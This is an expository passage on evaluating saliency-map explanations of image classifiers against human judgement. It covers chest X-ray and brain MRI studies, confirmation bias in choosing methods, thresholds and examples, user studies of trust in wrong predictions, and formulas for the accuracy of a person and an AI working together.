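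For the same reason, if one network had separate outputs for "safe", "lively" and "beautiful", Eigen-CAM would produce a single map for all three. Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence from the network's outputs as a strength. When they altered photographs slightly so that VGG-16 changed its answer, the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical. This is useful for finding an object despite a classifier's mistake, but the map doesn't show why the classifier changed its answer. In another of their examples, VGG-16 gives a picture a probability of 0.543 for "dogsled" and 0.133 for "collie", and Eigen-CAM highlights the collie.

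A map can match human annotations well without using the label. In Muhammad and Yeasin's test on ImageNet with VGG-16, boxes drawn from Eigen-CAM maps failed the overlap test on 47.7% of images, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM. The comparison is imperfect because the other methods' rates cover only photographs that the network classified correctly. Still, if a photograph has one main object, the strongest activations will often fall on it whatever the label. Ignoring the label is a bigger problem with chest X-rays, because if a patient has both an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung, a network's Eigen-CAM map is the same for both findings.

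Later papers describe the same limit. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM doesn't reflect the contribution to a class prediction. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) leaves Eigen-CAM out of a test of how maps change with the class for this reason, but also cites evidence that Eigen-CAM's maps closely match features of the predicted class.

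Eigen-CAM depends on the model in one respect, because training on safety ratings shapes the feature maps. It can show which parts of a street the network responds to strongly. XGrad-CAM uses derivatives of the model's score, so the objection to Eigen-CAM doesn't apply to it, but it still ranked first on evaluation scores that had no baselines.

### Five radiologists and 91 X-rays

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues included both baselines that the Helsingborg study lacked. They used recordings of five radiologists who each dictated reports on the same 91 chest X-rays. The classifiers learned 14 labels from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection. One of the two network designs had attention gates, which multiply the feature maps by a learned mask so that some positions count more than others.

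The researchers scored every saliency map against the average gaze of four of the five radiologists, repeating this for each possible group of four. To get the human ceiling, they scored the fifth radiologist's gaze against the same four. Their first chance level came from an outline around the lungs and heart, which contains no information about disease.

They also used shuffled scores, because radiologists look at much the same places on every X-ray. To calculate the shuffled correlation, they took a map's correlation with the four radiologists' gaze and subtracted its correlation with the average gaze for all the X-rays, with the lungs aligned. A map unrelated to either gaze pattern scores zero.

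| Used as the map | Correlation | AUC | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.790 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | 0.735 | −0.187 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.678 | 0.029 | 0.529 |
| Grad-CAM, without attention gates | 0.437 | 0.696 | −0.067 | 0.522 |

Measured by plain correlation, the lung outline matched radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did, so the score can't show whether a map reflects a particular X-ray or just where lungs are. Grad-CAM scored well below both.

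On shuffled correlation, Grad-CAM on the gated network scored 0.029 and another radiologist scored 0.028. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be as similar to radiologists' gaze as other radiologists' gaze is, and that the maps "excel" at marking the places that get more attention than usual. The two scores are nearly equal, but the other radiologist's score, which serves as the ceiling, is barely above zero. Both scores have a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.055, which is about twice as wide as the ceiling score itself.

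The subtraction also makes two very different maps look alike. The other radiologist's map correlated at 0.632 with the four colleagues' gaze and, by implication, at 0.604 with the average gaze map, a difference of 0.028. For Grad-CAM, the figures are 0.343 and 0.314, a difference of 0.029, although its map resembles the colleagues' gaze far less. Shuffled AUC gives a clearer result, with Grad-CAM halfway between chance (0.5) and the human ceiling (0.558).

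The best-matching maps don't explain any single decision either. Grad-CAM produces one map per label, and the researchers tried three ways of combining the 14 maps. On plain correlation, both networks scored best when all the maps were averaged equally, whether or not the network had detected the finding. Averaging only the maps for detected findings lowered the score from 0.437 to 0.252 without gates and from 0.343 to 0.194 with them. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues say this is probably because radiologists have to check for every abnormality, including those a patient doesn't have. The averaged map resembles that search, while a map for one label is supposed to show the evidence for that label.

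The result is easier to interpret when the X-rays are split by diagnosis. On the 74 abnormal ones, the shuffled AUC was 0.538 for Grad-CAM and 0.566 for another radiologist. On the 17 normal ones, Grad-CAM was at chance (0.497), and the radiologists reached only 0.532. When nothing conspicuous is visible, radiologists have little reason to depart from their usual search in the same way. These scores suggest that, on abnormal X-rays, the combined maps contain some information about where radiologists look beyond their usual pattern.

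### Radiologists' outlines, finding by finding

Saporta and colleagues tested how well saliency maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and three others independently outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Both groups knew which findings each patient had. The second group also marked the most representative point of each finding for the pointing game. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, generally did best among seven explanation methods, so the researchers compared it with the radiologists in detail.

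The chest X-ray study included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong classifications wouldn't lower the saliency maps' scores. It also averaged the results of 30 trained networks, which located findings better than a single network did. These choices made the comparison fairly favorable to Grad-CAM.

| Finding | IoU, Grad-CAM against radiologists | Pointing game, Grad-CAM against radiologists |
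|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Support devices, such as pacemakers | Among the lowest Grad-CAM scores (0.163) | 0.357, against more than 0.9 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Significantly higher | Not significantly higher |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 56.1% higher | Not significantly higher |
| Average of all ten findings | 26.6% lower | 29.4% lower |

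These figures come from the July 2022 preprint, and the journal article puts the average IoU gap at 24.0%. Grad-CAM did significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven in the pointing game. The percentages are relative to the radiologists' scores. Even their best average IoU was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart, because experts draw the edges of a finding differently.

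Grad-CAM could outscore radiologists at locating consolidation partly because experts may draw its vague boundary differently. A broad patch may then overlap with one expert's outline more than another expert's drawing does. The advantage disappeared in the pointing game, which only requires agreement on a central spot. Saporta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both overlap and pointing game scores.

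The network detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM usually pointed outside them. The map may be too coarse. It has only 14 × 14 cells, and the X-rays are usually about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covers roughly 140 pixels in each direction, more than a thin wire can fill. The gap was also larger for small findings and for long or irregular ones, which fits this explanation. But the network might have recognised devices from something nearby, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

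Saporta and colleagues acknowledge this, and they conclude that developers shouldn't use saliency maps to judge whether a network looks in the right place.

The comparison lacks a chance level. Saporta and colleagues note that an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs appears in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, while lesions can be anywhere. They leave the effect on the scores to future work. A fixed patch over the heart might score well for one finding and badly for another. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) discusses such baselines under the name "position nulls".

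### What followed in radiology

The Stanford outlines have become a standard test, so later researchers can use the published human scores as an upper limit. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) used the outlines to compare a network with built-in explanations against Grad-CAM and two related methods. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used the published radiologist and Grad-CAM scores as baselines for language models that can read images.

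In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the pointing game on 520 of the Stanford findings with two newly trained networks. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists therefore remains, although the networks and the choice of X-rays differ from those in the original study.

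The score again depended heavily on the finding. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which also supplied the networks' training images, DenseNet-121 scored 96.4% for enlarged hearts but 48.7% for all findings together. The boxes for these X-rays are a weaker reference than the Stanford outlines. As *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* points out, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding, so the boxes can't be used to estimate how well a human would score.

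Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct diagnosis. For each map, they divided the share of heat on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. Evenly spread heat scores 1, and a map with 90% of its heat on a chest that fills 60% of the image scores 1.5. They then calculated how often a correct detection scored higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 is chance, and did the same for the network's confidence.

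| X-rays from | Heat on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, USA | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford, USA | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.618 | 0.685 |

These results are for DenseNet-121. Heat on the chest was clearly informative about errors only in Hanoi, and confidence was more informative at every site. Chapagai and colleagues then trained an error detector on NIH data, with and without the heat score. Adding the score made the detector worse in Hanoi because the detector had learned a pattern from the NIH data, where false alarms had slightly more heat on the chest than correct detections with similar confidence. Across both networks and all the sites, the data ruled out an AUC improvement of more than 0.011 from adding the score.

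They suggest this is because, when a network confidently predicts a disease that isn't there, it is responding to something that looks like the disease and is usually also in the chest.

Chapagai and colleagues use a coarse measure of plausibility, since a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the right lung. But they cite a study by Zain and colleagues that measured overlap with radiologists' boxes on the Hanoi data and also concluded that a good match isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis. Neither result shows how radiologists would use the maps, which would require a study with radiologists.

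Chapagai and colleagues checked that their Grad-CAM maps depend on what the network had learned. When they gave DenseNet-121's final layer random weights, the new maps had a correlation of only 0.03 with the originals. The same change would not alter an Eigen-CAM map, because Eigen-CAM does not use that layer.

### What a complete report contains

The gaps in these studies suggest what the protest team should publish with its own comparison.

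- The report should name who labelled the training images and who supplied the human reference, and quote the instructions each group received. It should give the number of people per image as well as the total, and say whether they knew the label beforehand.
- It should explain how the team chose the images and whether it left out the classifier's mistakes.
- For each explanation method, it should specify the layer and the output that the map explains. If the map would be the same for every output, readers need to know.
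- It should give the formula for each score, along with any rescaling or threshold, and a worked value for one image. A reader could then have checked the Helsingborg cosines in a few minutes.
- Next to every score, it should print a human ceiling and a chance level based on the subject's usual position, both calculated on the same images.
- It should include confidence intervals, separate results for each label or type of image, and the number of methods and settings the team tried.
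- Any test of the map against the model belongs in a separate table.

With the numbers from the earlier grid example, the main result could read: "The maps for 'protest' had an IoU of 0.33 with the regions our coders circled, compared with 0.43 for a central blob and 0.60 for the coders among themselves."

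## How expected-looking maps get accepted

Readers can't tell from an IoU of 0.33 how many maps the protest team looked at before it chose the ones it scored. Someone may have switched explanation methods because the first one marked the pavement, or picked the photographs for the paper by how sensible their maps looked. Each of these choices adds to the confirmation risk. People can make them in good faith, since a map that marks the pavement looks like a mistake.

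### Choosing settings by how the map looks

To compute a saliency map, the team has to choose an explanation method, a layer of the network and a threshold above which the software colours a region. These choices rarely have one right answer, so the team may be tempted to keep the ones that give the most sensible picture. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a study of 25 machine learning practitioners, 32% of whom chose an explanation method by its plausibility.

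In the earlier example, the method showed placards 90% of the time for a sound model and 60% of the time for one that used the watermark, so a single map of placards raised the team's confidence that the model was sound from 50% to 60%. Suppose the team instead tries three settings and keeps any map that shows placards. If the settings' errors are independent, at least one map shows placards 99.9% of the time when the model uses placards (1 − 0.1³) and 93.6% of the time when it uses the watermark (1 − 0.4³). The odds that the model is sound rise by a factor of only 1.07, so the team should be 52% confident. In practice, errors tend to occur together, so trying several settings weakens the evidence less than this, but readers can't work out by how much unless the team reports how many settings it tried.

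A Grad-CAM map from an early layer is finer and follows outlines more closely than one from a later layer. If the last layer gives a blurry patch of pavement, a team may switch to an earlier one for that reason and get a map of the placards simply because lettering has many edges.

A threshold can hide the evidence that matters most. If the heat is 2.0 on the placards and 1.0 on the watermark, a display that colours only values above 60% of the maximum shows the placards but not the watermark.

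*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports a display choice of this kind. The researchers studied a language model that answers questions about short texts, where a saliency map colours words instead of parts of an image. People who explained their own answers highlighted about 15 words per text, so the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words of each machine-made map, hoping to make it more "human-like". The cutoff also changed which explanation method better matched the human highlights. Integrated gradients, which averages a model's derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one, beat a version of LRP by two to five percentage points when every word's score was counted. When only the top 15 words were counted, the LRP version matched better.

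Choosing the most plausible method can also produce more misleading maps, which convince people even though the prediction is wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compares 16 methods on brain scans. It counts a map as misleading if its plausibility, measured as the share of its heat inside the tumour, is much higher than the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Methods with higher average plausibility had more misleading maps. This partly follows from the definition, because a map's plausibility helps determine whether it counts as misleading. But the result does show that choosing by plausibility also raised the scores of maps for wrong predictions.

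### Explaining away odd maps

Any map may misrepresent the model, but people tend to blame the explanation method only when the map looks odd. Grad-CAM's coarseness is a fair reason to doubt a map that marks the pavement, but it applies equally to a map that marks the placards. Suppose 30 of the team's 100 maps look odd. If the team drops them as failures of the method, it can report that every remaining map marks the placards, regardless of what the classifier uses.

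*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. In one, by Balayn and colleagues, people treated the highlighted features as relevant if the prediction was correct and as irrelevant if it was wrong. A person who reasons this way would miss a model's reliance on a watermark when it leads to correct labels. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, maps helped people judge a faulty model more realistically when it relied on a shortcut. But when the fault was that some of the network's weights had random values, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

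Viewers can also replace what a map shows with their own opinion. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words coloured at random. They asked how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The colour had the strongest effect on the 7,500 answers, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to emotionally strong words, which they would probably have used to classify the review themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would matter.

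Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured area. Schuff and colleagues again found an effect of length with German sentences and with scores from a real explanation method. The effect disappeared when they replaced the colours with bar charts. The experiment used only text, but large patches on a photograph might mislead people in the same way.

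An odd map can also lead to confirmation bias. According to Müller, some AI developers stopped looking for other problems once they had found one apparent problem in a few maps. A team that discovers the watermark should keep checking, because the classifier may also rely on grey skies.

### A few figures in place of a check

Kim, Meister and colleagues point out in *HIVE* (2022) that papers often argue that a method is interpretable by showing a few examples. A few good examples are easy to find. If the protest team has 500 photographs and only 5% of the maps mark the placards, it still has 25 to choose from. Authors may also choose examples only from correct predictions. Pafla and colleagues cite Rudin's warning that explanations shown only for correct predictions can give people undue confidence.

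A random sample supports a much stronger claim. If the team draws 20 photographs at random and all 20 maps mark the placards, it can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all its maps do (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it draws 60 and all 60 maps mark them, that minimum rises from 86% to 95%. The team needs separate samples for correct and wrong predictions, because a single sample from an accurate classifier will contain few mistakes.

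Readers can look for signs that expectation has influenced a published result, and the team can guard against each one.

| Where expectation enters | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | The paper shows one method and doesn't say whether the team tried others | Name the method before computing any maps, or report every method tried |
| Network layer | The layer is unusual, or changes between figures, and the paper gives no reason | Choose the layer on practice photographs, then leave those out of the results |
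| Colour threshold | The cut-off or colour scale changes between figures | Fix one cut-off in advance and print the full map next to the cut one |
| Example images | Every figure shows a correct prediction and a tidy map | Let software draw the images at random and publish the whole draw |
| Odd maps | The paper mentions the method's limits only next to odd maps | Run the same follow-up test on equal numbers of odd and sensible maps |
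| A few figures as proof | The paper gives no count of how many maps look like the ones shown | Have people outside the team judge a random sample and report the count |

These signs are worth asking the authors about, but they don't prove that anything went wrong. For instance, an unusual layer may be the right choice for a new kind of network.

A team that fixes its choices in advance can still explore. It can try every method and layer it likes on 50 practice photographs and then write down a plan, such as "Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer, cut at 20% of the maximum, 60 new photographs drawn at random". The team reports the new maps even if they look odd, and can describe any further attempts as exploration. The plan should also state how the team will handle a map that marks the pavement, because once the team has seen one, it will find it hard to treat that map the same way as one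 that marks the placards.

### Blind raters and decoy maps

The people who judge the maps shouldn't know which ones the team hopes they will prefer. Pafla and colleagues told participants that every explanation came from an AI, even the highlights that people had made. This kept opinions about humans and machines from influencing the ratings. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

Blinding works best together with decoys, which are maps that can't explain the prediction the rater is shown. The protest team could mix its real maps with maps from other protest photographs, edge-detector output and blobs at the centre of the image. All the maps need the same colours and similar smoothness, or raters will recognise the decoys by their style. If raters call 80% of the real maps sensible and 75% of the decoys, a map's sensible appearance is very weak evidence about how this classifier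 works.

Müller describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which people estimating ages from photographs of faces were no more accurate with normal saliency maps than with distorted ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that real saliency maps helped people classify images no more than maps of visually striking areas, which software had computed without using the classifier.

The test can expose an uninformative map, but it still measures human agreement and not faithfulness.

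### Belief in wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total. They tested heat maps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. They also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, networks that justify a label by matching parts of the image to patches from training photographs. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the label names so that participants couldn't just check whether the picture showed, for example, a sparrow.

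| Explanation | Images | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

The paper's headline figure, that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, is about the average of the last column, which measures how often people judged a wrong prediction to be correct after seeing an explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no group that saw predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, because the labels were hidden. The figures therefore can't show how much the explanations increased belief, and some participants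 may simply tend to answer "correct".

The small gap between the last two columns is better evidence that the explanations did little to help participants spot errors. For Grad-CAM on birds, a participant's verdict of "correct" multiplies the odds that the prediction is right by only 1.08 (72.4 / 67.2). On ImageNet, the factor is 1.28.

People's confidence also had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map overlapped the object, so overlap doesn't explain why they believed the predictions. Overlap might matter more when people know the label and so know which object to expect.

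In a second task, participants saw four predicted labels for one image, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct label. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier's first choice was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps thus helped people less when the classifier was wrong. The Grad-CAM version of this test cost $70 for 50 participants, so a small team could afford to repeat it.

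Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving.

### Neurosurgeons and readers of text

Experts also agree more often with predictions whose maps match their own judgement. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans as high or low, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's grade with a heat map. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

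| Final decision | Number of decisions | Mean rating of the map | Middle half of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the AI | 649 | 6.45 | 5 to 9 |
| Different grade | 95 | 3.82 | 2 to 5.5 |

The difference is large, but agreement is only a weak sign that a doctor accepted the AI's advice. With two possible grades, a doctor who ignored the AI would still often choose the same one. Doctors may also rate a map as less plausible because they think the AI's grade is wrong. The paper adjusts for how easy each scan was and still concludes that plausible maps increase agreement, but this adjustment doesn't show whether the map influenced the doctor's view of the grade or the reverse. A stronger test would give doctors the same scan and AI grade, and decide at random who sees the more plausible map.

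More agreement helps only if predictions with plausible maps are more likely to be correct. A theorem in the same paper shows that otherwise a doctor and an AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

Pafla and colleagues asked 136 people to judge eight answers, four of them wrong, to questions about short texts, so accepting every answer would lead to mistakes. People found highlights made by humans more helpful than those made by either of the two explanation methods, but they didn't judge the answers significantly better with them. Those who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to do worse. Participants who saw integrated gradients rated their explanations lowest for helpfulness and trust, yet scored best at judging the answers, although the differences in scores between groups were not significant.

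The researchers suggest that people judge a map by whether it matches what they think is relevant, and call this danger "explanation confirmation bias". A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can do more harm than a poor explanation. The link between trust and poor performance may be weaker with a more accurate AI, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong.

### Higher trust, similar faithfulness

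People's trust in a classifier can rise sharply while its saliency maps become hardly more faithful. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how they trained classifiers but kept the explanation method the same. One version had ordinary training, and a second had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to fool the classifier. A third version added a step that smooths the feature maps inside the network. Each saliency map showed the derivative of the label's score with respect to each pixel.

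The researchers showed the maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which classifier had produced each map. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the classification based on the map. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for Fashion-MNIST first, then CIFAR-10.

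| Training | Trust | Faithfulness of the maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 0.22 and 0.20 | 89.9% and 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 0.21 and 0.23 | 79.9% and 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 0.23 and 0.24 | 80.3% and 80.8% |

Adversarial training accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust, and smoothing added only 0.06. Smoothing had a larger effect on how strongly students felt that a map gave enough information to understand the decision, a rating that rose from 2.99 to 3.33.

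The faithfulness score measures how much removing the map's highest-ranked pixels reduces the classifier's performance. It rose by 0.01 on the clothes and 0.04 on the photographs. Scores can differ by much more than this. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.42 and the plain derivative scored 0.20. Removing pixels may affect the three classifiers differently, so small differences between their scores mean little. The scores also come from 1,000 images that all three classifiers labelled correctly, not specifically the 20 that the students saw.

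The classifiers the students trusted more made about twice as many mistakes on normal images, but they resisted tampering far better. On CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the classifier, accuracy rose from 4.8% with ordinary training to 53.9% with the smoothed version. That could be a good reason to trust the smoothed version, but the students had only the maps to judge from. In their comments, they called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for reasons such as "better matches the object". A scattered map would be rated just as poorly if it were scattered because the classifier really does use scattered pixels.

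### When maps help people find errors

Müller's review covers research up to February 2024, and its results are mixed. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had saliency maps with people who had no explanation. In at least one respect, maps improved performance in 55% of these studies, worsened it in 30% and made no difference in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes.

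The task explains much of the variation. Maps rarely helped when people had to classify images themselves. In one medical study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors recognise disease that was present but also led them to find disease in healthy patients.

The evidence was most favourable to saliency maps when people were looking for faults in a model. Developers told interviewers that maps help them notice when a model attends to unreasonable parts of an image. In two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend a normal one, although they didn't fully reject the biased model. The explanation method can also matter. When Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a model had relied on an artefact in the data, Grad-CAM helped, but people who used integrated gradients did no better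 than chance.

In about a quarter of the 68 studies, researchers had deliberately introduced a bias into the predictions or the maps, so participants had a specific fault to look for. Faults that nobody planted may be harder to notice. The protest team can still use the approach by asking its blind raters what the classifier might be using besides placards, instead of whether the map makes sense.

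## Why a match with people does not show what the model used

If the protest team draws its photographs at random, blinds its raters and beats the central blob, it has good evidence that its maps resemble human judgement, but it still doesn't know what the classifier used. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that researchers should stop using human agreement to choose or improve explanation methods.

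Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that two assumptions people make about human explanations do not automatically carry over to saliency maps. When a coder justifies a label by pointing to the placards, listeners assume that the placards played a part in the decision. They also assume that people with good reasons tend to reach good decisions. These assumptions make it feel natural to judge a saliency map by whether it matches human judgement. But a human agreement score does not test whether the map shows what the model used, or whether sensible-looking maps go with correct predictions, so researchers have to test the first and then the second.

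Classifiers make mistakes and learn shortcuts, and people want explanations largely to catch these problems. Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore compare an explanation method to a peer reviewer, or to a red team, a group that attacks its own company's software to find weaknesses. Choosing a method because its explanations match human judgement would reveal little about the model, just as an editor who chose reviewers for their agreeable reports would learn little about the papers.

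### Three causes behind one score

For any one image, the agreement score $P$ in Jin, Li and Hamarneh's definition depends on the human reference $E_{\text{human}}$, the explanation method and the model:

$$P = \text{similarity}\big(E_{\text{human}},\ \text{method}(\text{model}, \text{image})\big)$$

A low similarity score can mean that the classifier uses unsuitable regions, that the saliency method misrepresents the classifier, or that people are wrong about which regions matter. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) lists these three possibilities and notes that similarity alone can't distinguish them.

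High scores are just as ambiguous. If the protest classifier relies on the watermark, a method that shows this accurately might get an IoU of 0.02 against the coders' regions, while one that highlights any lettering might get 0.50. A team that ranks the two methods by IoU will pick the second, even though it obscures the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

In an extreme case, a map could match human judgement without depending on the model at all. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes the explanations. These may be convincing, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. The equivalent for images would be software that has learned to draw the coders' regions on any photograph. Its maps would match the coders' regions very well whichever classifier they were supposed to explain. *A Unified Study of Machine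 Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that scores for agreement with people compare a map with people's prior knowledge, which may not match how the model actually works.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh extend this argument with a causal diagram. In it, faithfulness depends on the map and the model, while plausibility depends on the map and the human reference. They infer that, once the map is known, its match with human judgement provides no further information about its faithfulness.

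That conclusion is too strong for the protest team. It holds only if the model and the human reference have no common source, but here the classifier was trained on the coders' labels. Coders who look for placards produce labels that can be predicted from placards, which makes it more likely that the classifier learned to use placards too. A match with the coders is therefore some evidence that it did. Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge that human knowledge shapes the training data, but reply that a model never fully reproduces that knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat the coders' regions as the correct answer, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a match with them as evidence.

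### Choosing the method that agrees most

A team can raise the agreement score even after training its classifier, by switching explanation methods. Jin, Li and Hamarneh give an example in which an AI is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept an extra 5% of its predictions because a new method's maps are more plausible. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a tenth of those extra acceptances are wrong, so doctors accept wrong predictions in another 0.5% of cases. Similarly, a method chosen for its plausible maps is more likely to hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut such as a watermark.

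The example leaves out what the doctors would have decided on their own. The extra acceptances include correct predictions in 4.5% of all cases. If the doctors alone would have been right on only 70% of the cases where they newly accept the AI's prediction, they would have given correct answers in 3.5% of all cases. They would then accept more wrong predictions with the AI but make fewer mistakes overall, because the AI is more accurate than they are on these cases.

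In Jin, Li and Hamarneh's comparison of 16 methods on real maps, the more plausible methods had more misleading maps. The data come from *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023). Five networks, identical except for their random starting weights, graded brain tumours as high or low on the same 74 scans, giving 370 maps per method. On average, the networks were right 89.5% of the time.

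The cut-off for a misleading map was a gap of 0.75 between the share of heat inside the tumour and the probability the network gave the correct grade. If 90% of the heat is in the tumour and the network gave the correct grade a probability of 10%, the gap is 0.80 and the map counts as misleading. A map with 60% of its heat in the tumour cannot count, whatever the network predicted. Across the 16 methods, the rank correlation between average plausibility and the percentage of misleading maps was 0.84.

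Much of that correlation follows from the definition, because all 16 methods explained the same predictions and only the heat in the tumour could change the count. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because only about 39 of the 370 predictions were wrong and several may concern the same scan.

The methods also differed in faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh say that an ideal comparison would include only methods above a set level of faithfulness. Five of the 16, including LIME and SmoothGrad, had similar faithfulness scores, between 0.48 and 0.53. The same trend appeared among these five, but they were too few for a statistical test.

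A misleading map can also be faithful. A network that mistakes a low-grade tumour for a high-grade one has probably responded to the tumour, so a map that marks the tumour is probably faithful. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a wrong conclusion with plausible reasons logically invalid, but a valid argument can reach a wrong conclusion if one of its plausible premises is false. They are still right to warn that a map can't help a doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones when both come from the same region.

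### When a person and an AI can beat the better of the two

Doctors who work with an AI hope to be more accurate together than either would be alone. Whether they are depends on which suggestions they accept. Write $m$ for the AI's accuracy, $h$ for the person's accuracy, $a_r$ for the share of the AI's right suggestions that the person accepts, and $a_w$ for the share of its wrong ones. If the person decides alone after rejecting a suggestion, and the two make their errors independently, the team's accuracy is

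$$t = h + m(1-h)\,a_r - h(1-m)\,a_w$$

The second term is the gain from accepting right answers that the person would have missed. The third is the loss from accepting wrong answers where the person would have been right.

The theorem in Jin, Li and Hamarneh's paper covers the case in which plausibility is unrelated to correctness. If people accept suggestions because the maps look plausible, they then accept right and wrong ones equally often. With a single acceptance rate $a$, the formula shrinks to

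$$t = h + a(m-h)$$

This always lies between $h$ and $m$, so the team can't beat its better member. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate and the person 70%, and the person accepts 60% of the suggestions, whether or not they are right. Out of 100 cases, the person accepts 60, of which 48 are right, and decides 40 alone, of which 28 are right. The team scores 76%, less than the 80% it would have scored if the person had accepted every suggestion.

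Now suppose the person accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right on 800, and the person accepts 720 of these. The person also accepts 60 of the 200 wrong suggestions. The person decides the other 220 cases alone and gets 154 right. The total is 874 correct decisions, or 87.4%.

| Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Team accuracy |
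|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| 90% | 30% | 87.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 84.4% |

The last row shows what a team risks by switching to more plausible maps. The person accepts more of the right suggestions, but accuracy falls by three points because the maps for wrong predictions are also more convincing.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh's second theorem gives the condition for a team of a person and an AI to outperform its better member. With these accuracies, a person who accepts 30% of the wrong suggestions has to accept more than 59.2% of the right ones. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the person only has to accept a larger share of the right suggestions than of the wrong ones. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also simulated teams that each judged 2,000 cases. When plausibility was unrelated to correctness, no team outperformed both of its members.

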